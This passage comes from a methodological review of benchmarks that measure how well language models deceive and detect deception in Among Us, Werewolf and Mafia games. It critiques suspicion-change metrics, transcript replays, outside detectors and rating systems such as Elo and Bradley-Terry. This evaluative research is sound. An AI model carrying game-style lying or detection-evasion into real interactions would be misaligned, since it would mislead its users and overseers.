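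The spread of the results contradicts the strongest form of this claim. For the DeepSeek model, suspicion change had a standard deviation of 0.15 over 311 impostor-meeting samples. The average was so close to zero that the falls in suspicion must have nearly balanced the rises, so impostors left many meetings less suspected than before.

The negative averages aren't good evidence of absent deception either, because good listeners would produce them even against a skilled liar. Let p be a listener's suspicion of a player before the discussion, and let A be the suspicion after it, which depends on what the players say. The argument has four steps:

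1. A listener who updates correctly can't expect to become more or less suspicious on average, or they should have changed their suspicion already. Over all players whom they suspect at p, impostors and crewmates together, the average of A is therefore p.
2. Some discussions are more likely when the player is an impostor. By Bayes' rule, a discussion x that leads to suspicion A(x) has probability P(x | impostor) = P(x) × A(x)/p.
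3. Averaging A with these probabilities gives the expected suspicion of a true impostor: E[A | impostor] = E[A²]/p.
4. Since E[A²] equals p² plus the variance of A, the expected suspicion of a true impostor is p + Var(A)/p. A variance can't be negative, so this is never below p.

The expected change in suspicion for a true impostor is therefore −Var(A)/p. It is zero if the listener learns nothing about the player from the discussion, and negative otherwise.

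For example, suppose a listener thinks a player has a 0.25 probability of being an impostor, and the discussion is equally likely to move this to 0.4 or 0.1. If the player is an impostor, the probability of the higher value is 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8. The expected suspicion after the discussion is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the suspicion change is 0.25 − 0.34 = −0.09. This value is typical for AmongUs-X, yet in one meeting out of five the impostor misleads the listener and suspicion falls to 0.1.

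A better liar makes the discussion less informative. If suspicion moves only to 0.3 or 0.2, the expected change is −0.01. The better liar's average score is closer to zero but still not positive. We can therefore infer little about skill from the sign of the change, though we may be able to infer something from its size.

But the size of the suspicion change also depends on the listeners. In self-play, a model that detects well makes its own impostors seem less skilled at deceiving. Across the 21 models, detection skill and suspicion change correlated at −0.75, as we would expect if better listeners learned more from the discussions. The DeepSeek model with the suspicion change closest to zero also had the second-lowest detection score, so its impostors may simply have faced weak listeners.

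#### Limits of the argument

The argument applies to the average over all the impostors a listener might face, not to each model separately. Suppose listeners meet two impostor models equally often and can't tell them apart. Suspicion could fall by 0.03 on average against one model and rise by 0.13 against the other, for an overall rise of 0.05. A model in cross-play can therefore lower suspicion on average even against perfect listeners. In self-play, listeners face only one impostor model, so the argument applies to that model if its crewmates update correctly for those games.

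It also doesn't apply to meetings or messages that the experimenter selects by what a player said. Yang and colleagues found that after a wolf directly accused someone, models' suspicion of the wolf fell by an average of 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. If villagers accuse others more often than wolves do, listeners have some reason to trust accusers, and wolves who accuse benefit from that trust. Wolves who stay silent may draw more suspicion. The drop was only 0.08 points for models with at least 30 billion parameters. When those models already distrusted the wolf, an accusation raised their suspicion of it by 0.47 points.

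Finally, the models don't update perfectly. Their self-play suspicions in AmongUs-X are poorly calibrated, although Mirakhor calls every model "a calibrated Bayesian on this task". If that description were true, the negative averages would follow from the mathematics and couldn't show that deception was absent. Because the suspicions are poorly calibrated, a positive average was possible. But poor calibration can also produce a negative average, for example if crewmates start with too little suspicion of everyone and the discussion corrects it.

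The software's warnings about detected lies and crewmates' claims to have seen the kill also come between the two suspicion reports, so the measure wrongly counts their effect on suspicion as an effect of the impostor's speech.

A useful first check would be to compute the same measure for innocent crewmates. In the example above, average suspicion of an innocent player falls from 0.25 to 0.22. If suspicion of innocent players also rose in AmongUs-X, the discussions would be raising suspicion of players in general, and the negative averages would be weak evidence about impostors in particular.

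### Replaying the same meeting

To find out what the impostor's words contributed, the experimenter needs to know what the listeners would have thought without them. Because the players are software, the experimenter can save the game when the meeting opens and run the discussion again with a different impostor. The listeners, their memories and the evidence against the impostor stay the same. The effect is then

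Effect = average suspicion after the reference version − average suspicion after the model's version

Suppose crewmates suspect Red at 0.25, and then a witness says that Red used a vent. If Red says nothing, suspicion rises to 0.9. If Red answers well, it rises only to 0.7. Red's suspicion change is then 0.25 − 0.7 = −0.45, but the effect of speaking is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.20. Unlike suspicion change, the effect of speaking can be positive even when the listeners update correctly.

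The choice of reference version determines what the effect means:

- A silent impostor shows whether speaking helped at all. Silence can itself look suspicious, though, so beating it may take little skill.
- A truthful impostor shows what the lies added. The experimenter has to decide what truthful means here, because almost any lie will do better than a confession. Allowing the impostor to say only true things, without requiring it to confess, is a harder test.
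- An impostor played by a fixed reference model allows the fairest comparison of several models, since each takes over the same difficult or easy situations.

Experiments need repeated runs because language models give different answers to the same prompt. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved 30 seven-player Werewolf games at the start of each day and ran 4,335 replays of those days. In most replays, software reworded one player's messages without changing their content. In the replays where it changed nothing, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. A researcher who compared a single reworded replay with the original would therefore mistake much of this random variation for an effect of the rewording.

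Li and colleagues subtracted the noise by comparing the reworded replays with unaltered ones. They also reduced it by reusing all the models' replies from before the designated player's first reworded message. The share of votes that changed was about four percentage points higher with simpler or richer language than with a neutral paraphrase, but no effect on votes remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither the range of language nor politeness affected how reliable the other players found the speaker.

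Li and colleagues varied only the wording in their experiment, so it doesn't show how much a false alibi or accusation would change people's minds. They mainly measured how many votes changed and how far reliability ratings moved, regardless of direction. A study of deception would also need a signed measure, to distinguish gaining trust from losing it.

The number of saved meetings matters more than the number of replays of each one. If the effect varies between meetings with a standard deviation of 0.15, then 100 meetings from different games give a standard error of 0.015, small enough to detect an effect of 0.05. Replaying ten meetings ten times each reduces the noise within those meetings, but the ten meetings may not be typical.

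An easier alternative is to edit the transcript. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) does this to test whether a Werewolf player's reasoning depends on the evidence it cites. The software changes that evidence in the game log and prompts the model to infer the same player's role again. An experimenter could similarly delete or replace an impostor's messages and ask a listener for a new suspicion report. This isolates one listener's reaction, but the other players' replies remain in the transcript. If Red's alibi is deleted but Green still says "Red's alibi makes sense", the alibi may still influence the listener.

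### Asking an outside reader

A model that took no part in the game can also judge how well the deceivers hid. The same model can read every game, including old ones, so the deceivers are not judged by listeners of different skill. *Hidden in Plain Text* uses this method to compare models with people. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and guessed which two players were mafiosi. It read each game several times, stopping at the end of a different day each time.

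The detector found at least one mafioso in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. It found both mafiosi in 8.1% of the model ones and 12.6% of the human ones. The paper concludes that models deceive better than people do.

The difference is too small to support this. The percentages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts, which count each game up to four times. Even if the transcripts were independent, the standard error of the 6.3-point gap would be 7.1 points. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so random guesses would find a mafioso in 40.3% of them, compared with 37.8% of the model games. Subtracting these baselines reduces the gap to 3.8 points. The paper describes the result as consistent across days, but on the fourth day the detector did better on the model games, scoring 78% on nine of them and 62.5% on eight human games.

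A larger sample would still leave other explanations for a lower detection rate. The detector has to tell mafiosi from honest players, so its accuracy depends on how both groups talk. If GPT-4o's honest players make vague accusations and defend themselves at length, they may sound like mafiosi, which would make the mafiosi harder to detect even if they deceive no better.

The detector may also have had more trouble with the model games because of their length, which is unrelated to deception. Each model game contained nearly 30,000 words (about 269 messages of 110 words each), compared with about 430 words in each human game. The paper argues that length wasn't a problem because accuracy improved as the detector read more days. But each night's victim is known to be innocent, which makes guessing easier. In a ten-player game, ruling out two victims raises the chance of naming at least one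 mafioso at random from 38% to 46%, and ruling out three raises it to 52%. Accuracy could therefore improve even if the detector learned nothing from the extra conversation.

A better comparison would put human and model mafiosi into games with the same kinds of honest players and limit everyone to messages of similar length. Several detectors, including people, should read the transcripts, in case one detector finds a particular writing style hard to judge. The experimenter should also ask the players whom they suspected. An outside reader's mistake shows that a mafioso was hard to identify from the transcript, but the players may have known who it was.

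## Turning results into Elo and other ratings

If two models each win half their games as impostor, one against sharp crewmates and the other against careless ones, the first has done better. Unlike a win rate, a rating takes the opponents' strength into account. This works well for comparing models in the same role, but it is less reliable for comparing a model's deception with its own detection, or for summing up a model in a single number.

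### How Elo works

Arpad Elo devised the Elo system for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. After the game, the rating changes by

K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one game can move the rating. An unexpected result moves it more than an expected one.

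Golechha and Garriga-Alonso adapted Elo to teams. Their Deception Elo compares each impostor's rating with the average rating of the crewmates in that game, and Detection Elo does the same for crewmates. Every model starts at 1500, and K is 32.

Suppose the five crewmates average 1500, and the two impostors are rated 1550 and 1450. Their expected scores are 0.571 and 0.429. If the impostors win, the stronger one gains 32 × 0.429 = 13.7 points and the weaker one gains 18.3. If they lose, the stronger one drops 18.3 points and the weaker one drops 13.7. The formula doesn't use the partner's rating, so the impostor rated 1550 would gain the same 13.7 points with a partner rated 1200 or 1800.

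Golechha and Garriga-Alonso prefer Elo to a win rate because Elo has no upper limit. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool. A Deception Elo of 1600 can't be compared with a wolf rating from another benchmark, and adding stronger crewmates to the pool can lower it even if the impostor plays as before.

### Dependence on the order of games

Elo updates ratings one game at a time, so the order of the games matters. If a player starts at 1500, wins ten games against opponents rated 1500 and then loses ten more against opponents with the same rating, the player's final rating is about 1452. If the losses come first, it is about 1548.

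Favouring later games makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve or decline between games, so there is no reason to favour the later ones.

With K = 32, Elo weights recent games heavily. Near even odds, each new game reduces the influence of all earlier ones by about 4.6%, so the last 50 games carry about 90% of the weight. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's 2,054 games, each of the 18 models played impostor about 228 times. A single Elo pass through these games would give each rating a standard error of about 53 points, compared with about 23 if every impostor game counted equally.

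Their bootstrap may remove much of this problem, because they averaged the ratings over the resampled sets of games. If the software replayed each sample in the order drawn, averaging smooths out the effect of order on the ratings. The intervals would still include the variation caused by order, and would be more than twice as wide as they should be. If the software kept the games in their original order, the average would still give more weight to later games.

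### What the rules alone do to a rating

In plain Mafia with two mafiosi and five villagers, random voting gives the mafia 77% of games. If equally skilled models produce the same result, Elo attributes it to the ratings, and the two sides drift apart until the gap predicts a 77% win rate:

400 × log₁₀(0.771 / 0.229) = 211 points

The 211-point gap reflects the rules and doesn't measure skill. The majority's average falls further below 1500 than the deceivers' average rises above it, because every game updates five ratings on the majority side and only two on the deceiving side. If both sides use the same formula, the deceivers settle at about 1560 and the majority at about 1349.

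Ratings can still be compared within a role, because the rules raise or lower all the ratings in that role by about the same amount. This helps when a benchmark's rules are unclear. Foaster states in one place that wolves win when they equal the villagers in number and in another that they must outnumber them. In a published game, two villagers still get to vote against two wolves, so the software seems to require wolves to outnumber villagers. Which rule applies affects how high the wolf ratings are but should have little effect on their order.

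A model's deception rating can't be meaningfully compared with its detection rating, because a model rated 1560 as impostor and 1349 as crewmate may be exactly average in both roles.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso partly allow for this. They plot Deception Elo against Detection Elo and draw a line with a slope of 1 through the point where both ratings are average. They find that most reasoning models fall above the line and conclude that progress at the frontier favours deception over detection. The line corrects for the difference between the two scales' centres, but not for the difference in their spread.

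Impostor ratings spread more widely than crewmate ratings because an impostor is one of two on its side, while a crewmate is one of five. Suppose a side's strength is the average of its members' strengths, and a model is 100 points better than average in both roles. It raises its side's strength by 50 points as an impostor but only 20 as a crewmate, so its ratings settle at about +50 and +20. This puts the model 30 points above the line, although it is equally good at both roles. A model 100 points worse than average in both roles lies 30 points below. Strong models would therefore seem to specialise in deception even if none did, so this finding needs a check that adjusts for the difference in spread.

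A simple adjustment is to subtract the average rating in each role and divide by the standard deviation in that role. A model that is one standard deviation above average as impostor and half of one above average as crewmate is then stronger, relative to other models, at deception than at detection. This doesn't mean that it deceives better than it detects, because the adjustment gives both sets of ratings the same spread. If models truly differed more in deception than in detection, the adjustment would hide that difference. Random error also widens the spread, especially in the role with fewer games.

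### Log-odds and Bradley–Terry

The simplest alternative to Elo is to put the role win rate p on the same scale:

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 50% gives a rating of 0, and 60% gives 70. The rating doesn't depend on the order of games, but it also doesn't account for who the opponents were. This matters a lot if each model meets only a few chosen opponents. If the software instead assigns models to seats at random and each model plays hundreds of games, as in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, all the models face nearly the same average opposition, so the omission matters little. As with d′, rates of 0% and 100% need a correction, such as adding half a win and half a loss to the record.

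The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve as Elo but fits all the games at once, so it accounts for the opponents without depending on order. For hidden-role games it needs a role term:

P(impostors win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(h + a − b) / 400))

Here a is the impostor model's deception rating, b is the crewmate model's detection rating, and h is the advantage that the rules give the impostors. If a side has several models, its rating can be the average of their ratings. The software searches for the values that make the observed results most likely. If h is 211, a is 50 and b is 30, the impostors should win 79% of games.

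The two kinds of rating have no common zero, because adding 100 to every deception rating and subtracting 100 from h leaves every prediction of the formula unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero for each kind, usually its average. As a result, the ratings can't show whether models in general deceive better than they detect, however many games are played. The chance baseline can supply an outside reference point. If the mafia wins 70% of games under rules that give it 77% with random votes, the models' play has helped the town by 64 rating points.

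Each game size needs its own role term, h. In AmongUs-X cross-play, the role advantage across the four sizes ranges from 380 points for the crewmates (four crewmates against one impostor) to 10 points for the impostors (four crewmates against two impostors). If all sizes shared one h, a model that played more of the four-against-two games as impostor would look like a better deceiver than it is.

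*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model to combine results from ten games, weighted so that games with many results don't dominate. An adaptive scheduler assigns more matches to pairs whose order is still uncertain, which saved 61.7% of the episodes. Because close rivals then meet more often, raw win rates are misleading, and the rating has to account for opponents.

The scheduler counted each episode of the two team games as four records, which overstated the savings for those games. The same mistake in a rating calculation would halve the standard errors.

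### How many games a rating needs

Foaster gives each model one Elo rating as wolf and another as villager. With about 30 games per model as the wolves and a 50% win rate, the standard error is 9 percentage points, or about 63 Elo points, so a 95% interval extends about 125 Elo points each way.

Foaster's wolf ratings include 1242 for Grok 4 Fast, 1168 for Kimi K2 and 1134 for Grok 4. If each rests on about 30 games, even the largest of these gaps, the 108 points between the two Grok models, is only 1.2 standard errors. The ratings are too imprecise to support Foaster's description of Grok 4 as sitting "between top‑tier control and mid‑pack volatility". Reporting a newer version of Kimi K2 at 1172.3 also suggests more precision than the data have.

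For comparison, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* tool computes Bradley–Terry ratings from people's votes between chatbot answers. In an example with about 140,000 comparisons, the top model has a rating of 1124, with a 95% interval from 1118 to 1131. An interval that narrow for a role rating would take roughly 10,000 games per model in that role.

### Team games and TrueSkill

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, describes each player's skill by an average μ and an uncertainty σ. A new player's rating moves quickly because σ is large, and it settles as σ shrinks. This is useful when researchers add models to an existing leaderboard. To rate teams, TrueSkill adds up the members' skills. The chance that side 1 wins is

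Φ((sum of μ on side 1 − sum of μ on side 2) / √(sum of (σ² + β²) over all players))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and β represents the luck in a single player's performance.

Adding up players' skills makes sense when both teams have the same number of players doing similar jobs, but not when five crewmates face two impostors. With the usual starting values (μ = 25, σ = 8.33, β = 4.17), the crewmates' skills total 125 and the impostors' total 50, so the formula gives the crewmates a 99.9% chance of winning. An ordinary impostor win would then count as a huge upset. The experimenter can avoid this by averaging each team's skills and adding a role term. When one model controls each whole side, the side can count as a single player.

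None of these formulas separates one team member's contribution to a win from another's. *PandaSkill* (2025), a rating system for the team video game League of Legends, instead rates players on their individual performance statistics, with a separate model for each in-game role. A hidden-role version could rate crewmates on their suspicion reports and impostors on how the crewmates' suspicions changed. It would have the same weaknesses as those measures, but a model would no longer gain points just because its partner played well.

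A rating computed from wins measures winning, whichever formula is used. Mirakhor computed role ratings with Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill and found that impostor ratings were only weakly related to change in suspicion under all three.

### Why one number per model can fail

An overall rating doesn't show whether a model is better in one role than another. Suppose a model is 100 points above average as impostor and 100 below average as crewmate, and the rules favour neither side. Against average opponents, it wins 64% of games as impostor and 36% as crewmate. Its overall record is even, so a single rating predicts a 50% win rate in both roles and is wrong by 14 percentage points in each.

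Random seating also gives the roles unequal weight. In eight-player Werewolf with two werewolves, a model is a werewolf in only a quarter of its games, so its overall rating depends mostly on how it plays for the village.

#### The 26 pairs in AmongUs-X

In 26 of the 37 pairs, the crewmates came out ahead whichever model played them. Role imbalance alone would produce this result in even more pairs, so it doesn't show that a model's strength depends on its role.

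Crewmates won about 73% of cross-play games, and each pair of models played an average of about 92 games in each direction. If all the models had been equally good, crewmates should have won most games in both directions for nearly all 37 pairs. The 26 pairs where this happened therefore show only that crewmates had an advantage, which one rating per model plus a role term could also explain.

The other 11 pairs are more informative because the impostors won at least as often as their opponents in one or both directions. To do that over an even mix of the four game sizes, impostors must perform about 200 Elo points better than average models would. Differences between models were therefore sometimes large enough to overcome the disadvantage the rules give impostors.

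Comparing the crewmates' win rates in the two directions makes better use of the games. If model A wins 90% of its games as crewmate against B, and B wins 65% as crewmate against A, the pair is one of the 26, yet A is clearly stronger. With 92 games in each direction, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so this 25-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

Games between only two models, A and B, can't show whether the stronger one is better at deceiving, detecting or both. The model that wins more often as impostor must also win more often as crewmate, because each impostor win is a loss for the other model's crewmates. If A wins 35% of its games as impostor and B wins 10%, then A wins 90% as crewmate and B wins 65%.

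Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that Llama 3.3 70B was the better impostor and Phi-4 the better crewmate in 400 games involving the two models. If the models always faced each other, the one that won more often as impostor would also have won more often as crewmate, so the result can't be a comparison between them. It must come from games in which a model also played against or alongside itself, or from comparing each model's own two roles, which role imbalance distorts. To separate deception from detection, both models need to play against the same third models.

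### Cycles

A single rating also fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If the favorite in each pair wins 70% of the games, all three players have even records overall, so Elo gives them the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues call this inability to handle cycles a central weakness of Elo for ranking players in multi-agent games.

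Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, extend Elo to represent cycles. In the simplest version, each model has an ordinary rating and a point (x, y) that describes its style. The natural log-odds that model 1 beats model 2 are

r₁ − r₂ + x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

where r is the rating on the natural-log scale. If three models have equal ratings and their points lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, the style term is 0.87 for each link in the cycle, which gives a 70% win rate. The extra numbers need more data, however, and with few games they will mostly fit noise.

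Separate ratings for deception and detection can't produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when the players in each pair take both roles equally often under the same rules. The Bradley–Terry model with a role term predicts that A beats B overall exactly when A's two ratings add up to more than B's, and these sums can always be ranked. A cycle that persists over many games would therefore show that the role ratings miss something, such as a style of lying that fools only certain models.

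Small experiments produce many false cycles. Seven models form 35 groups of three. If coin tosses decided which model won each pair, a quarter of the groups, or about nine, would form a cycle. With ten matches per pair, as in Foaster's experiment, a few cycles are no evidence that models have different styles.

A clearer example of how a ranking can mispredict the result between two players comes from poker. On Game Arena, Kaggle's platform for games between language models, ten models played 20,000 hands per pair (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). GPT-5 Mini finished far behind all the others in total winnings but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

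### The equilibrium rating in Game Arena

Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard, which Kelly (2026) presented in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating". This rating is meant to weight each comparison by how much it matters, so that the results don't depend on which models or tasks are most numerous.

A model's plain average win rate depends on which other models are entered, as the cycle above shows. If somebody enters two more copies of model C, A's average win rate falls to 40% because A loses to C, and B's rises to 60% because B beats C, though neither A nor B has changed. Ordinary Elo ratings shift in the same way. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which developers who tried to maximise their models' Elo ratings ended up specialising in whichever skill the test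 questions covered most.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues base the Werewolf rating on Liu and colleagues' method, which treats evaluation itself as a game. Google DeepMind's *polarix*, a software library for these ratings, shows how it works:

1. The analyst makes a table of each model's score on each task. For Werewolf, the tasks can be the roles and the scores the win rates in them.
2. Three imaginary players then make choices. One picks a task, and the other two each pick a model. The model players gain by beating each other on the chosen task, and the task player gains when the two scores are far apart.
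3. The software finds an equilibrium, meaning a set of probabilities for these choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone.
4. A model's rating is the payoff from always picking that model, while the others keep to the equilibrium, minus the payoff at the equilibrium itself.

In a simpler game where two players pick models from the cycle, each player picks A, B and C one-third of the time in equilibrium. All three models get a rating of 0. A fourth model that wins 40% of its games against each of them would get −10 percentage points. Adding copies of C doesn't change the ratings, because the copies share C's one-third.

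Balduzzi and colleagues achieved this protection against copies for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that some extensions to more players lose it. A game with three players can also have many equilibria, and the rating depends on which one the software selects. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a selection rule that recognises duplicates and near-duplicates.

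Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues computed their Werewolf ratings from 31,472 games and the intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. The overall rating is the sum of contributions from the werewolf, seer, doctor and villager roles. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as seer, and GPT-5 Mini had negative contributions in every role.

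Liu and colleagues define ratings so that none can exceed zero, since nobody can gain by deviating from an equilibrium. But Game Arena's chart marks zero as the break-even point, and its top models have positive contributions. Either the leaderboard measures ratings from a different reference point, or the equilibrium is only approximate. The ratings are therefore safer to use for ranking models than as exact gains in win rate.

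Each contribution also combines the model's skill in a role with that role's weight in the equilibrium. Suppose a model wins 2 percentage points more often than its equilibrium rivals as werewolf and 10 points less often as seer. If the werewolf role is picked 70% of the time in the equilibrium and the seer role 30%, the contributions are +1.4 and −3.0. With the weights reversed, they are +0.6 and −7.0. The model's apparent strength as a werewolf has more than halved, though its play is the same. Adding a new model to the leaderboard can change the weights in this way.

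Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary Elo mixes a model's skill with the luck of its role. Separate ratings for each role already solve that problem and are easier to interpret. The equilibrium rating is more useful for handling cycles and near-duplicate models, such as several versions from the same developer. For a claim about deception, the werewolf contribution is more relevant than the overall rating, but it should appear beside the plain werewolf win rate so that readers can tell a change in play from a change in the weights.

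## Choosing opponents and teammates

The mafioso won 8 of 100 games of Mini-Mafia when Grok 3 Mini filled every seat, and 54 when Mistral 7B, an older and weaker model, did. But when Costa and Vicente put each model in the mafioso's seat against the same opponents, Grok 3 Mini won more often in all five line-ups they tried. Grok 3 Mini looked like the weaker deceiver in the first comparison because its mafioso had to fool a villager also played by Grok 3 Mini, the best detector of the ten models.

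Experimenters fill the seats in four main ways:

| Design | Who plays | What the win rates can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One model in every seat | The gap between a model's deception and its own detection | Two strong skills look like two weak ones |
| Cross-play | One model per side | Each model's strength on either side | Needs many pairs of models |
| Mixed tables | A random model in each seat | What one model adds to a side of strangers | Teammates dilute its effect |
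| Fixed opponents | The same models in all seats but one | Differences between models in that seat | The result may not hold for other opponents |

### Self-play

When a model plays against copies of itself, its win rates in the two roles add up to 100%, so they measure only how well it deceives relative to how well it detects deception.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games, including a six-player Werewolf game. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the werewolves won 37% of games and the villagers won the other 63%. Against the other nine models, it won 89% of its games as the werewolves and 96% as the villagers. The self-play results alone would suggest that GPT-5 Mini was a mediocre werewolf, although it was very good at both roles.

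The same problem affects measures based on suspicion. Mirakhor interprets the correlation of −0.75 between detection skill and suspicion change in AmongUs-X self-play as a trade-off between detection and deception, but self-play could produce a similar correlation without any trade-off within models. Suppose that suspicion change equals the impostor's deceptive skill minus the listeners' detection skill, and that the two skills are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of σ across models. Detection skill and suspicion change then have a covariance of −σ² and standard deviations of σ and √2 × σ, so their correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

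Cross-play results support this explanation. When Mirakhor's impostors faced other models, their suspicion changes got worse on average, and they worsened most for the models that had done best as impostors in self-play. Some of those models had probably done well because their own crewmates were easy to fool.

Self-play is still useful for checking whether a game is balanced or how a rule change affects it, because it doesn't require choosing opponents. It is also very common. Song and colleagues complain that most studies reduce the game to self-play, which produces formulaic dialogue.

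### One model per side

Cross-play separates deception skill from detection skill because each deceiving model faces several different detectors. It works best when every model meets the same opponents equally often. In He and colleagues' tournament, each pair of models played each hidden-role game six times, with each model playing each side three times.

AmongUs-X has much less complete coverage of possible pairings. Its 20 cross-play models could form 190 pairs, but only 37 pairs played, so each model met fewer than four opponents on average. Of the 37, 25 were between open-weight models and 12 included a closed model. Any comparison between open and closed models is therefore based on at most 12 pairs.

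With so few opponents, the choice of rating matters. For crewmates, detection skill correlates at 0.81 with Mirakhor's log-odds rating, which ignores who the opponents were, but at 0.44 with Bradley–Terry ratings. Mirakhor treats the two results as equivalent, but the first correlation could be inflated, because a model that happened to face clumsy impostors would both win more and detect more accurately.

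Using one model per side also makes all teammates copies of each other, and copies tend to make the same mistakes and repeat one another. Work by He and colleagues describes this in the game Insider, where the group must guess a word that one player, the Insider, secretly knows. The players then try to identify the Insider. In games with Qwen3-1.7B as the group, the other players repeated one player's accusation word for word. Five copies of a crewmate may provide much less than five independent judgments.

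### Mixed tables

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso drew a model at random for each of the seven seats. This shows how a model plays with a mix of other models, which helps predict what one deceptive model would do in a varied group. But each model has less effect on the result because its teammates also influence it.

As with the ratings in the previous section, one model's 200-point advantage adds 100 points to the average of a team of two impostors, but only 40 to the average of a team of five crewmates. Differences in detection skill therefore look smaller than equally large differences in deception skill.

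#### Two experiments that disagree

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that frontier and reasoning models were much better than smaller models at deception, but that the smaller models were comparable at detection. Mirakhor instead concluded that greater capacity improves detection but not deception. In AmongUs-X cross-play, the models' win rates ranged from roughly 27% to 95% as crewmates and from 8% to 38% as impostors. The crewmate range is about twice as wide in log-odds.

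Dilution could produce this disagreement even if the models' skills were the same in both experiments. Suppose the best and worst models are 400 points apart in detection and 200 apart in deception. With one model per side, detection differences look twice as large as deception differences. At a mixed table, the 400-point gap shrinks to 80 and the 200-point gap to 100, so deception differences look larger.

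We can't tell whether dilution is the whole explanation. If one sharp crewmate can convince the rest, a side may be stronger than its average member, and dilution matters less. The two experiments also tested different models. AmongUs-X included very small ones, which may have widened the range in detection. It also gave impostors ready-made alibis, which probably helped poor liars the most and narrowed the range in deception.

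Refitting the ratings with a formula that uses the average skill of each side's members would help, because it estimates how strong each model would be if it filled a whole side. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published summaries of all 2,054 games, so the ratings can be refitted without running new games.

The refitted ratings would be imprecise, though. The standard errors for a model's effect on its side are about 23 rating points as impostor and 15 as crewmate, the role it played more often. Undoing the dilution multiplies these errors by two and five, to 46 and 73, so the detection ratings are less certain even though they come from more games. For the same number of games, mixed tables provide half as much information about deception as tables with one model per side, and a fifth as much about detection.

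### Fixed opponents

The most direct way to compare models in one role is to change only the model in that role. An experimenter can also hold a whole side fixed. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tested one trained model as the villagers against many models as the werewolves, with 100 games per opponent. These games were meant to test whether the training carried over to new opponents, but they can also help compare the werewolves. The villagers' F1 score for inferring roles, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.523 to 0.643. Because the villagers were always the same model, a lower score suggests that the werewolves were harder to identify.

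Costa and Vicente varied one role at a time in Mini-Mafia. In each line-up, one of five "background" models played the other two roles.

#### The Mini-Mafia formula

Costa and Vicente propose that the mafia's chance of winning, p, follows

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is the natural log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the finding, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them.

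The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The mafioso's and detective's skills matter only through the difference m − d.
- If m equals d, the villager votes at random between the two, so p is 0.5.
- If v is zero, the villager also votes at random.

Costa and Vicente start with a general function of v and m − d and approximate it to second order, using a constant, v, m − d, their squares, and their product. The second assumption rules out the constant and the terms that contain only v, and the third rules out the terms that contain only m − d, which leaves only the product.

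For example, if m is 0.5, d is 1 and v is 2, the log-odds are −1 and the mafia wins 27% of games. With a less sensitive villager, whose v is 0.5, the mafia wins 44%. If the mafioso is instead the more skilled player, with m at 1 and d at 0.5, the mafia wins 73% against the more sensitive villager and 56% against the less sensitive one.

Costa and Vicente call v "detection", but it measures how strongly a villager responds to the better case, which may be the liar's. A high v therefore helps the town only when the detective is more skilled than the mafioso. With Grok 3 Mini as mafioso and villager, the mafia won 8 of 100 games when Grok 3 Mini was also the detective, but 72 when Llama 3.1 8B was. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama never revealed its role, so the villager often had no finding to believe.

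#### Fitting the formula

Each of the ten models has three parameters, one per role. Costa and Vicente estimate all 30 together by Bayesian inference. They start with a broad normal distribution around zero for each parameter and treat the mafia's wins in each line-up as binomial, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The software then finds the range of parameter values that fits both the starting distributions and the results.

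Adding the same number to every m and d leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling every m and d while halving every v. Costa and Vicente therefore set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. Deception and disclosure share a scale, and equal values mean an even contest. Detection has a separate scale, so the formula can't be used to compare a model's skill at deceiving with its skill at detecting.

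#### A worked prediction

The formula can predict one line-up from three others with the same villager. Suppose GPT-4.1 Mini (G) is the villager, and DeepSeek V3.1 (D) is both the mafioso and the detective. The log-odds are

v(m_D − d_D) = v(m_D − d_G) + v(m_G − d_D) − v(m_G − d_G)

where v is GPT-4.1 Mini's sensitivity. Costa and Vicente's results for the three line-ups on the right are:

- DeepSeek as mafioso and GPT-4.1 Mini as detective: the mafia won 58%, which gives log-odds of 0.323.
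- GPT-4.1 Mini as mafioso and DeepSeek as detective: 36%, or −0.575.
- GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles: 37%, or −0.532.

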